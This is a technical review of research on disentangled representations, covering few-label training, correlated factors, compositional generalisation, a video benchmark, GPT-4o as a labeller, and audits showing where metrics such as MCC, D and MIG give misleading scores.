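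Dividing a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000 gives a measure of how quickly it learns. In these experiments, higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. The clearest exception was 3D Shapes, where models with a higher MIG or a higher Eastwood and Williams disentanglement score (D) had higher ratios when the classifier used boosted trees. The ratio can be misleading. Some AnnealedVAE models had a high ratio on Scream-dSprites only because their accuracy was poor with any number of examples.

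This does not prove that disentanglement is useless. Few of the models were well disentangled, and predicting one factor at a time does not depend much on how the code arranges the factors. Locatello and colleagues point to 2019 work on visual puzzles that require reasoning about how factors change across a series of pictures, where disentangled representations did let models learn from fewer examples. They argue more broadly that a claimed benefit needs to be demonstrated for a specific task and a specific notion of disentanglement.

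### Selection and training with a few labels

The theorem that unlabelled data cannot determine the factors does not apply when some of the images have labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) asked how many labels are enough. They trained over 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and 3D Shapes, with 100 or 1,000 labelled images. On dSprites, 100 images are about 0.01% of the data.

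In one set of experiments, 23,040 models were trained without labels, and labelled images were used only to choose among them. MIG and D computed from 100 labels generally ranked the models much as the test scores from 10,000 images did, except that neither predicted the Modularity test scores well. SAP worked less well with 100 labels because it requires a classifier for every factor, and one factor in Cars3D, the type of car, has 183 values.

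The labels did not have to be accurate. The researchers grouped the values of each factor into at most five bins, replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, or labelled only two of the factors. Binning did no apparent harm, and random labels did little. Leaving out factors had a larger effect, but the ranking remained useful. They advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than a few factors precisely.

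A further 28,800 models used 90% of the labelled images for training and the rest for selection. Their training objective had an added term that rewards the first unit for following the first factor, the second unit for following the second, and so on. With 100 labels, this beat using the labels only for selection in 70.5% of trials, each of which used a random dataset and test score. The figure was 64.8% with binned labels, 67.5% with noisy ones and 50.0% when only two factors had labels. An encoder trained on the labelled images alone did worse than models that also used the unlabelled ones, so the unlabelled images helped.

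These results make disentanglement practical where the factors are known. They are not evidence that it emerges by itself, because the additional term specifies the one-unit-per-factor pattern in advance. The labels came from the datasets, with errors added artificially, so the experiments did not test how consistently people would label a less clear-cut factor.

### Correlated factors

In real data, people with long feet tend to be tall. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to see what happens when two factors are correlated in this way. They drew the training images so that the values c₁ and c₂ of one pair of factors followed

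p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² )

where α matches the ranges of the two factors. A small σ keeps the pair close to a straight line, and the other factors stay independent. In the unsupervised part of the study, they trained the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. The table gives the average entanglement score of the correlated pair, which is higher when the two factors are harder to separate in the code. σ is a fraction of the factors' range.

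| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and direction of view | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: the two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The entanglement of the other pairs barely changed. The effect is large on 3D Shapes but modest on the other two datasets, where the models did not separate the factors well even without a correlation. Scores for the whole model could fail to reflect the problem because they average over all the factors.

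When the correlation was strong, the models typically used one unit for movement along the line, where size and direction increase together, and another for small departures from it. This is the same rotated code as before, but here the training objective favours it. The units are independent under a VAE's prior, so if one stood for size and another for direction, the model would also generate combinations that never occur in the data, which would lower the probability it gives to the real images. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of such data only if its code is entangled.

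Träuble and colleagues argue that a model should not simply encode the correlation, because it may not hold elsewhere, for example in a different age group, and because users may want to change one factor alone. Fairness is also a concern, since if one of the two factors is a protected attribute, such as sex, a prediction of the other factor from an entangled code will depend on it. Their measure of unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation.

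The simpler of the two remedies tested leaves the trained model unchanged. It uses a few labelled images to find the two entangled units, fits a linear regression from these units to the two factors, and replaces the units' values with the predictions. On 3D Shapes with σ = 0.2, 100 labels reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15. Linear regression fails if the two factors are mixed across more than two units or if a factor has no natural order.

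The other remedy is to train the model on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, without labels for which one. The model estimates which units encode the factors the two images share and averages the encoder's output for those units. With this training, D was often perfect on 3D Shapes, however strong the correlation, even though the pairs contained the same correlation.

Simon and colleagues' more recent alternative penalizes non-perpendicular effects and needs neither labels nor pairs, but their evidence for it when factors are dependent comes from artificial data.

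### New combinations of familiar factors

Träuble and colleagues also tested the best of their models trained on 3D Shapes images in which size and direction were strongly correlated. They gave it images with combinations of size and direction that had almost no chance of appearing in training. The model reconstructed these images well, although its code mixed the two factors. The codes of the new images extended the pattern of the training codes in a regular way. So a model can sometimes handle new combinations without having one unit per factor.

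Conversely, a highly disentangled model can fail to generalise to new combinations of factors, which is more damaging to the original hopes for disentanglement. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) left out different portions of the possible combinations during training. In the easiest condition, a single combination of all the factors was missing, such as a small heart at one position and angle, and highly disentangled VAEs could reconstruct it. The same kind of model failed in a harder condition where a whole range was missing, for example when it had seen squares on the left and other shapes everywhere, but never a square on the right.

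Montero and colleagues obtained the same result when they skipped the encoder and gave the decoder perfectly disentangled codes, so the result does not depend on a faulty encoder or on poorly disentangled codes. They conclude that disentanglement is not sufficient for the harder forms of generalisation, although it can make a model easier to interpret and some later tasks easier to learn.

This helps explain why earlier researchers had reported success. If very few combinations are missing, a new image closely resembles many training images, and the model needs to do little more than interpolate. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, reports that Lukas Schott and colleagues found similar limits when they tested 17 learning approaches in 2021. The follow-up also found that when a model failed, its encoder had usually placed the new combination in the wrong part of the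 latent space, so both the encoder and the decoder can be at fault. Models did better when the factors affected separate parts of the image. That may be why Träuble's model coped, since size changes the object while the direction of view mostly changes the room around it.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) suggests why perfect codes are not enough. In its experiments, networks learned to draw a blurred dot from its two coordinates, but the training images included no dots in one region of the picture. Although the input was fully disentangled, later layers mixed the coordinates again, and the networks drew largely by combining memorised training images. When the researchers forced the network to turn each coordinate into its own pattern of pixels before combining them, it could draw dots in the missing region. If this holds more widely, the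 decoder must also keep the factors apart, and testing the latent units alone cannot show whether it does.

How disentanglement relates to generalisation remains an open question. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) describes the early successes of disentangled VAEs as not robust. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out that Montero's experiments covered only unsupervised models and models that represent each object separately. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship "unclear".

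### Sequences with several factors

The datasets described so far consist of still images. In October 2025, a team at Ben-Gurion University published *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, a benchmark for video, sound and other sequences. Earlier work on sequences mostly separated what stays constant from what changes, such as a person's identity from their expression. This benchmark tests whether models also separate the individual factors within each group.

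The team compared six methods on six datasets, and their own method, SSM-SKD, performed best. For each sequence, it learns a matrix that turns the code of one frame into the code of the next. The matrix leaves one direction nearly unchanged. The method reserves this direction for everything that stays constant, with the constant factors in different coordinates within it. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

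| Dataset | Constant factors | Changing factors | SSM-SKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites (animated characters) | Skin, hair, top, trousers | Movement | 0.95 | 0.79 (MGP-VAE) |
| 3D Shapes (video) | Three colours, shape | Size, direction of view | 0.96 | 0.93 (VAE) |
| dSprites-Static | Colour, shape, two positions | Speeds of growth and rotation | 0.83 | 0.70 (β-VAE) |
| dSprites-Dynamic | Colour, shape, size, rotation | Two positions | 0.71 | 0.68 (sparse autoencoder) |
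| dMelodies-WAV (music) | Instrument | Key note, scale, rhythm, direction of two broken chords | 0.55 | 0.52 (β-VAE and SKD) |
| BMS Air Quality (hourly readings) | Station, year, month, day, season | None | 0.42 | 0.42 (VAE and β-VAE) |

SSM-SKD came first or shared first place on every dataset. It led on eight of the ten individual scores, including those for modularity, compactness and explicitness. Its predecessor, SKD, led on the two scores that test only whether a model can separate constant from changing content.

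The averages make the results on the harder datasets look better than they are. SSM-SKD's modularity was 0.92 on 3D Shapes but only 0.13 on the music data and 0.12 on the air-quality data. The air-quality factors are not independent, since the month largely determines the season. When the team trained SSM-SKD on real videos of people talking, the results were blurry, and an attempt to change a speaker's sex also changed the background.

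The benchmark scores groups of units, so it does not test the one-unit-per-factor definition. Although it is described as unsupervised, the team used labels to assign units to factors and to choose each method's settings from about 100 random combinations. The reported error ranges come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training, so they do not show how much the ranking depends on the training seed. This is a serious gap given the 14,000-model study, especially where the lead is only 0.03.

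### A vision-language model as labeller

Real videos rarely come with factor labels, so the same team used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to produce them. The model compared pairs of videos and listed the differences, which were grouped into factors such as hair colour. It then proposed a set of values for each factor and chose one for every video. On 100 videos of talking faces, its labels matched human labels every time for sex and 99% of the time for glasses, but only 72% of the time for lighting and 63% for shirt colour.

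The team also ranked the six methods by their average on four scores, once with GPT-4o's labels and once with the true labels, and calls the agreement between the rankings almost perfect. Recalculating the averages from their tables gives an identical order on Sprites. On 3D Shapes, the top two and the last place stay the same, but SKD moves from fifth place to third, and the rank correlation is 0.83. The scores were considerably lower with GPT-4o's labels. SSM-SKD's average dropped from 0.94 to 0.67 on Sprites, so scores based on the two sets of labels can't be compared with each other. Newer models would presumably label more accurately.

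### Leading methods in 2025 and 2026

For still images, the best-scoring method depends on the dataset and the metric. In Galperin and Köthe's 2026 comparison, their flow scored highest on 3D Shapes by D but not by MIG. On dSprites, the simplest benchmark, it fell well behind β-TCVAE, a VAE objective from 2018.

Some researchers have stopped using scores for single units. In *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider such scores unreliable for representations with many dimensions. Their method separates an image into a content vector and a style vector. They evaluate it by searching for images with matching content or style, including paintings and photographs in styles absent from training, and report better results than earlier methods.

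## Audits: do the metrics measure what the definition says?

When a trained model gets a surprising score, the cause could be the model or the metric, because nobody knows exactly how the model's units relate to the factors. An audit avoids this problem by replacing the model with a known formula. The tester draws factor values at random, computes the units from them with the formula, and checks whether the metric scores the resulting code correctly. The earlier calculations for the rotated code were small audits.

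### The audits of 2019 and 2022

In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Anna Sepliarskaia, Julia Kiseleva and Maarten de Rijke required a metric to give a high score to every code that has the property it is meant to measure and a low score to every code that lacks it, so one counterexample was enough to fail a metric. They evaluated the β-VAE metric, the FactorVAE metric and Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score (D) as measures of modularity, and SAP and MIG as measures of compactness.

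| Metric | Constructed code | Right mark | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE metric | Three units, each copying one of two factors at random | Low | 0.997 |
| FactorVAE metric | Three weighted sums of all three factors, such as 0.5v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.5v₃ | Low | 1.00 |
| D | Eleven units, each with 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of the others | High | 0.60 |
| D | One good unit, and one that carries very little information | Low | 0.96 |
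| SAP | Two units, each the 15th power of its own factor | High | 0.32 |
| SAP | Two perfect units, and a third that adds the 25th powers of both factors | Low | 0.98 |

The FactorVAE example is the most damaging. The metric assigns the sum in the table to v₁, but v₁ accounts for only 38% of its variance, no more than v₃ does. The 0.60 for D is less clearly a mistake, since a fifth of each unit's importance lies with the wrong factors and "relatively invariant" has no fixed limit. (The last SAP score should be about 0.90 by exact calculation, which is still far too high.)

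Only MIG met both requirements. But the proof assumes that the mutual information is known exactly, and it covers only compactness, so a unit that encodes two factors can still get the maximum score.

In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) changed one aspect of a code at a time. Most of their codes had eight independent factors and eight units, and the experiments used 20,000 samples.

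In the first test, a perfect code was replaced with random numbers in small steps. Most metrics fell from about 1 to about 0, as they should. With Lasso as the predictor, however, D and completeness (C) stayed above 0.3 for pure noise, because the few weights that Lasso keeps by chance make units appear specialised. Ridgeway and Mozer's Modularity score was also too high for noise. Scores that use mutual information dropped too quickly after a little noise, which pushes values into neighbouring bins.

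Next, they mixed each factor with its neighbour. The β-VAE metric stayed at 100% even when the factors were mixed in equal parts. With eight factors, fixing one makes two units vary less, and this pair of units is different for each factor, so the classifier can still identify which factor was fixed. With only two factors, an equal mixture reduces the metric to chance.

When each factor was copied into several units, C depended strongly on the predictor. With a random forest, C was 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four. With Lasso, it was a perfect 1.0 in both cases, because Lasso uses only one copy. MIG and SAP were 0 in both cases, so they did not distinguish two copies from four.

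Some scores fell in two further tests even though the code remained perfect. When the units became strongly curved functions of their factors, many scores fell because most of the values landed in a few middle bins. When the tester had labels for only some of the factors, the Modularity score and the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) fell for the same unchanged code.

Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness, computed with a random forest, are the best all-round choice. They warn that the forest is slow and needs careful tuning, and that D is accurate only to about ±0.03 even with 10,000 samples.

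They also argue that a good metric should not penalize rotation. They say a rotated code still keeps the factors independent, and the metric is just measuring it along the wrong axes. This argument fits the 2018 symmetry-group definition, but under the definition in *β-VAE*, a rotated code should score low.

A later paper, *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), describes another fault, which occurred often in its experiments. Many metrics match each factor to its most informative unit, even if another factor is already matched to that unit. In one trained model, size and colour were both matched to unit 2, although unit 1 was available for size. The remedy is to require a different unit for each factor, as the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) already does.

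### Disagreement about trained models

These faults would matter less if all metrics ranked real models in the same order. In the 14,000-model study, every metric except Modularity and, to some extent, the IRS had strong rank correlations with the others on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* variants. The correlations were mild on the remaining datasets. The β-VAE metric agreed particularly well with the FactorVAE metric, and MIG with D.

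Agreement on average still leaves room for large conflicts over single models. Two models of 3D Shapes looked about equally disentangled in their latent traversals:

| Model | MIG | D |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The first model scores twice as high on MIG, but the second scores clearly higher on D. The second may separate the factors more cleanly, because one unit of the first also slightly altered the object's shape. The second model's low MIG could come from factors that occupy more than one unit, which MIG penalises and D does not. DIP-VAE-I pushes every unit to vary, so such splitting would not be surprising.

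The metrics' formulas explain only part of their disagreement. MIG's, SAP's and C's formulas ranked models very similarly when applied to the same table of units and factors, but the table itself depended on the estimation method. For one model, object colour and size were the most entangled pair when importances were estimated with boosted trees, while direction of view and wall colour were the most entangled when mutual information was used.

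Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs with different settings on Cars3D and on SmallNORB and ranked them by each metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated, so two people who tuned the same model with different metrics would have chosen different settings.

### Four requirements for a metric

The most systematic audit dates from February 2026. Joshi and colleagues constructed codes for factors that were independent, correlated or tied together by exact formulas. Their usual setting had five factors and 1,000 samples. They ask four things of a metric:

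1. If the code stays the same function of the factors, the score should not change with the correlation between the factors.
2. The score should be 1 if the code recovers everything that varies independently, and lower if it misses any of it.
3. Extra units that leave the quality of the code unchanged should not change the score.
4. A code unrelated to the factors should score about 0.

No metric met all four.

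| Metric | 1. Correlation | 2. Missing factors | 3. Extra units | 4. Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | No | No | No | No |
| R² from all units | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| D | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| MIG | No | No | No | Partly |
| T-MEX | Partly | No | No | Partly |

T-MEX is a 2025 score based on conditional independence tests. R² performs best, but it is also the least demanding metric, since even the rotated code scores a perfect 1 on it.

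### Why correlated factors raise MCC

Suppose that position x and size s are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and that the code is

z₁ = x + εs, z₂ = εx + s

with ε between 0 and 1. The covariance of z₁ with x is 1 + ερ, and the variance of z₁ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Their correlation is therefore

r = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

By symmetry z₂ has the same correlation with s. This is also the best matching, so MCC = r. Subtracting r² from 1 shows what happens as ρ changes:

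1 − r² = ε²(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ε² + 2ερ)

The right-hand side goes to zero as ρ approaches 1 or −1, so MCC approaches 1 however strong the mixing. With ε = 0.8, which is close to an even mixture, the scores are:

| Correlation between the factors | MCC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 |

If two factors are almost copies of each other, any mixture of them is almost a copy of each, so a mixed code can get a high MCC. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, such a code scored as high as 0.97. D was too low instead, falling to nearly 0 for any noticeable mixing, which makes it hard to tell a code that keeps all the information from a useless one.

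### Why noise can score well

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the code with random numbers. This noise scored 0.83 on MCC when there were as many factors as units and half as many units as samples.

The reason is that MCC searches for the best match. With n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables is rarely exactly zero. It is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so the probability that its absolute value exceeds a level t is roughly exp(−nt²/2). Among m random units, about m · exp(−nt²/2) will exceed t for a given factor. The best unit lies near the level that only one is expected to exceed:

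m · exp(−nt²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 log m / n)

MCC averages these best matches over the factors. If there are enough units for every factor to get a good match, MCC is also about √(2 log m / n), and adding factors barely changes it.

For 10 units and 20 samples, the formula gives 0.48, well below the observed 0.83. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the formula's approximation, which is rough for small samples. This explanation seems insufficient, because the exact distribution of correlations would give a score of only about 0.4 for 10 units, 10 factors and 20 samples. The search for the best match certainly inflates MCC, but the size of the observed score remains unexplained.

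Their rule of thumb is also doubtful. They call MCC unreliable once there is more than one unit for every ten samples, but the formula depends on log m and n separately, not on their ratio:

| Units | Samples | Units per sample | √(2 log m / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |

The same ratio can therefore indicate a serious problem or almost none. A tester can avoid relying on the ratio by scoring random codes with the same numbers of units, factors and samples. This noise baseline matters most when there are few labels and many units, as in language models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* applies MCC to these models.

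### Why extra mixed units raise D

Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of units in a code whose units were all linear mixtures of the factors. D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with 10, although every unit was still a mixture. They don't derive this rise, but a small example shows how it can happen.

Let x and s be independent, and start with two mixed units:

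z₁ = 0.87x + 0.50s, z₂ = 0.50x + 0.87s

To recover x, a linear predictor must compute 1.73z₁ − 1.00z₂, and to recover s it must do the reverse. Both units matter for both factors, so D is only 0.05. Now add a third unit, an even mixture:

z₃ = 0.71x − 0.71s

There are now many ways to recover each factor. Lasso prefers the one with the smallest total weight, which is

x = 0.73z₁ + 0.52z₃, s = 0.73z₂ − 0.52z₃

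The predictor of x no longer uses z₂, and the predictor of s no longer uses z₁. Both units now count as perfectly modular, while z₃ counts as perfectly mixed. D, the importance-weighted average of the units' scores, is 0.59.

The first two units have not changed. D rose because it measures which units a predictor uses, not what the units contain, and with more units the predictor can more easily use a different set for each factor.

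MCC has the opposite problem, because it falls when each factor is split among more units. R² collapsed for a code with extra units that were non-linear functions of several factors.

### Missing factors and lost information

MCC is calculated only from matched pairs, so a code can omit factors without lowering it. Joshi and colleagues constructed a code that recorded only one of ten factors, and its MCC was 1. R², by contrast, fell in proportion to the number of missing factors.

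One audit proves that the disentanglement score D approaches 1 as the sample grows, no matter how many factors are missing, because a missing factor gives no unit any importance and so drops out of the weighted average. In the audit's experiments, however, D fell steadily as independent factors were removed.

The difference probably comes from how the predictor reports importance. Eastwood and Williams scale the importances for each factor so that they add up to 1, and tree-based predictors often do the same. For a missing factor, this scales up a few chance values until they also add up to 1. If ten factors are independent and the chance values are spread evenly, D would be 0.86 with nine factors left, 0.35 with five and 0 with one. Without the scaling, it would stay at 1. Readers can't tell from the metric's name which version a paper has used.

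A code can also encode a factor only weakly. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, point out that MIG and SAP go to zero as a code loses information, whether or not its units mix factors. If each unit has a correlation of 0.3 with its own factor and 0 with the rest, the code is perfectly modular, yet its SAP is 0.09. The drop in both scores at high β may therefore reflect lost information rather than entanglement.

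In a linear model with normal variables, training with any β above 1 provably leads to a code with no information. The proof assumes a decoder that learns its own noise level, so the result does not carry over directly to β-VAEs on images, which can keep plenty of information at β = 4. Adding a second penalty on reconstruction error kept the scores up over a wider range of β on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D.

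### The resistor: which factors should count?

A missing factor is a fault only if it belonged on the list. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit in which current flows through a resistor. Four quantities affect the sensors: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. One can measure each separately, but two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), V = IR

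where R₀ is the resistance at the reference temperature T₀ and α is a property of the material. Only two of the four quantities can vary freely.

A unit that records the voltage V follows one factor if the list of factors is temperature T, resistance R, current I and V, but it mixes two if the list is only T and I, since V = I · R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)). A code that records only T and I is complete by the shorter list but lacks R and V by the longer one. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right list depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation.

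The code with T and I would get the maximum score on their second requirement with either list, because it contains everything needed to compute R and V. This requirement is more lenient than the strict form of the definition, which requires a unit for every listed factor.

The metrics follow neither rule consistently. When a factor was a function of one other factor, as resistance is of temperature, leaving it out did not lower R² or D. When a factor depended on two others together, as voltage does on current and resistance, leaving it out lowered both scores. A sufficiently flexible predictor could in principle learn the product of current and resistance, but the predictors in these tests did not. MCC stayed at 1 in both cases, as it does when an independent factor is missing.

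Redundant factors can lower the score of a perfect code. If temperature and resistance each have their own unit, a flexible predictor can use either unit for either factor. Each unit then appears to encode both factors, and D falls below 1.

### Minimality and sufficiency

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) proposes a definition of disentanglement for factors that depend on one another. For example, a unit that records a fruit's shape also carries information about its colour. Under this definition, the unit counts as invariant to colour if it reveals nothing more about the colour once the shape is known.

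They express this with two ratios for a unit z, a factor v and the image x:

minimality = I(z; v) / I(z; x)

sufficiency = I(v; z) / I(v; x)

A unit is minimal if all its information is about its own factor, and sufficient if it has all the information that the image contains about that factor. Each unit's minimality is its highest value over the factors, and the overall score is the average over the units. For sufficiency, each factor gets the highest value over the units, and the overall score is the average over the factors. In practice, the values are binned, so I(z; x) becomes the entropy of the unit and I(v; x) the entropy of the factor.

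The dSprites codes from earlier are a simple test. The scores below use exact values, without further binning.

| Code | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for each position | 1 | 1 |
| Sum and difference of the positions | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Column and row packed into one unit | 0.50 | 1 |
| Cosine and sine of the rotation | 1 | 0.82 |
| Ten copies of the horizontal position, scored on all five factors | 1 | 0.20 |

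Minimality drops when a unit mixes factors, and sufficiency drops when a factor is split across units or missing. The cosine-and-sine code gets a mild penalty, whereas MIG gives it a 0.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the metrics on four constructed factors that ranged from independent to completely dependent. A perfect code always scored 1 on their own two metrics, but it scored below the maximum on the FactorVAE metric, MIG, SAP and Modularity when dependence was strong. Minimality, one of their two, was also the only metric tested that fell when they added irrelevant noise to the units.

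They then trained 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and 3D Shapes. Sufficiency best predicted how accurately a classifier could identify a factor's value from one unit, and minimality correlated most closely with the IRS. The first result follows almost directly from the definition of sufficiency, which measures how much one unit reveals about a factor.

One weakness is that the minimality score depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a unit copies a uniform, continuous factor exactly, and the tester sorts the factor into 10 bins and the unit into 20. The unit then has an entropy of 4.32 bits but shares only 3.32 bits with the binned factor, so its minimality is 0.77 instead of 1. The constructed factors avoid this problem because they had only five values each. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that binning becomes impractical for factors or codes with many dimensions.

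Almudévar and Ortega disagree more deeply with Joshi and colleagues about how a mixed code's score should change when its factors become more dependent. Joshi and colleagues want the score to stay the same because the code has not changed, but Almudévar and Ortega want it to rise because each unit's information is now mostly about its own factor.

Suppose two yes-or-no factors agree 99% of the time, and both units of a code copy the first factor. The code's minimality is 1. Its sufficiency is 1 for the first factor and 0.92 for the second, an average of 0.96, even though the code ignores the second factor. The 0.92 is a fair score for predicting the second factor in similar data, but neither unit responds if someone changes that factor alone. The definition in *β-VAE* concerns such changes, so the first requirement of Joshi and colleagues is closer to it.

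A tester can train the model on correlated data but score it on images in which the factors vary independently, as *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) does. This works when a simulator or a balanced collection can supply the rare combinations of factors. It cannot work for the resistor, because nobody can raise the voltage while holding both the current and the resistance fixed, so the tester has to shorten the list of factors first.

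### Checks for a sound evaluation

The following procedure is based on Joshi and colleagues' checklist for using metrics, Carbonneau and colleagues' advice on reporting them, and the failures described above.

1. List the factors, and state which of them are correlated or fixed by others. Without this, neither a missing factor nor a mixed unit has a clear meaning.
2. Choose a metric that matches the claim. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC where the theory promises single factors, and R² where it promises only the space that they span. For the one-unit-per-factor definition, R² alone is never enough.
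3. Before scoring the model, score a perfect code, a mixed code and a random code with the same numbers of units, factors and samples. If the metric cannot separate these three, its score for the model means little.
4. Report modularity, compactness and explicitness separately, and for each factor. An average cannot show whether a model is mediocre throughout or fails on a single factor.
5. Give the predictor, its settings, the bins and any scaling of the importances, and keep them the same for every model. When models differ in their number of units, compare them with constructed codes of the same sizes.
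6. Repeat both the scoring and the training. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, the DCI score on 3D Shapes fell from 0.84 to about 0.80 when some factors were correlated. With only three training runs and a standard deviation of up to 0.1, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

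## Single units in image generators, language models and brains

Photographs, sentences and the firing of neurons, unlike the audits and benchmark datasets, come without a complete list of factors. To apply the definition to them, researchers have to decide what counts as a unit and find a substitute for the factor labels, and both choices affect the scores.

### Style channels in StyleGAN

StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network that produces realistic faces. It turns a random vector z into an intermediate vector w of 512 numbers, then turns w into 9,088 style parameters, each of which adjusts one channel in one layer of the image generator. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) tested which of these three representations comes closest to having one unit per factor.

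They generated 500,000 faces and labeled them with 40 classifiers trained on the attributes in CelebA, such as smiling or grey hair. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common. For each attribute, they used only the 2% of faces with the highest classifier output and the 2% with the lowest. They then computed Eastwood and Williams's three scores.

| Stage | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
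|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate vector w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The gain in the disentanglement score (D) is probably not mainly due to the larger number of units, although more units can raise D by themselves. Wu and colleagues also tested a version in which each layer has its own copy of w, for a total of 9,216 units. On the same images, these units had a D of 0.54, compared with 0.63 for the style parameters.

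They also tested the effect of changing single channels. For each of 26 attributes, they ranked the channels by how much 1,000 faces with the attribute differed from the average face, then changed each of the top 30 to see its effect on the image. Sixteen attributes had at least one channel that controlled only that attribute. Gender, black hair and grey hair had exactly one each, while bangs had several, each for a different style. The other ten attributes, including "young" and "chubby", had none. The labels may be as much the reason as the generator, since looking young involves skin, hair and face shape together.

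To test invariance, Wu and colleagues changed one attribute and measured how much the outputs of classifiers for other attributes changed. When they edited gender, grey hair or lipstick, these outputs changed less than with two earlier editing methods. This is an imperfect measure because, if grey hair and age are correlated in CelebA, an age classifier may respond to the hair even when the face stays the same.

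### Diffusion models with separate units

A diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise, and it has no short list of latent units. Researchers therefore add an encoder that summarises an image in several vectors, called tokens, which guide the generation. Each unit is meant to be a whole token rather than a single number.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* uses 20 tokens and flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise towards an image. At each location in the image, the model divides this velocity among the tokens, and a penalty discourages any two tokens from both having large shares. On a rendered version of MPI3D, the penalty raised D from 0.64 to 0.71. The penalty suits some factors poorly, because an object's colour and its shape affect the same part of the image.

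The table gives D for this method and some of its competitors. The labels are the simulators' own factor values.

| Model | Type | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D (rendered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | VAE | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| DAVA | VAE | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| DisCo-GAN | Adversarial network | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| DisDiff | Diffusion | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| EncDiff | Diffusion | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
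| DyGA | Diffusion | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Flow matching | Flow | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The newer models score much higher than the VAEs, and their scores on 3D Shapes are close to the maximum. But the scores apply to principal components of the high-dimensional codes, so they do not show that the model's own coordinates each follow a single factor. The gains are also mainly in modularity. On MPI3D, increasing the number of tokens from 10 to 30 raised D from 0.65 to 0.76 but lowered completeness, as it had on 3D Shapes.

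Two 2025 papers report similar progress. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* uses the same encoder and decoder as DisDiff, but its DCI scores on 3D Shapes and MPI3D were 16–21% higher than those of the second-best method. Its method could change each of the six factors of 3D Shapes by swapping tokens between images. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* combines β-VAE codes with a denoising model to produce sharp images while keeping separate units. Its MIG and DCI scores matched or exceeded those of methods designed only for disentanglement.

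For photographs, the flow-matching paper uses CelebA's attribute labels. It measures how well each coordinate alone separates faces with an attribute from faces without it, and the score is the gap between the best coordinate and the second best. FactorVAE scored 0.14, DisDiff 0.31, DyGA 0.91 and the flow-matching model 0.91. Like MIG, this score is high when one coordinate predicts an attribute much better than any other, even if that coordinate also follows other attributes.

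### Colour in text-to-image models

Many text-to-image models generate in the latent space of a VAE, and the VAE's decoder then turns the result into pixels. These VAEs encode an image as a coarse grid with 4 to 32 channels at each position. They are trained with a β of about one millionth, which constrains the code very little.

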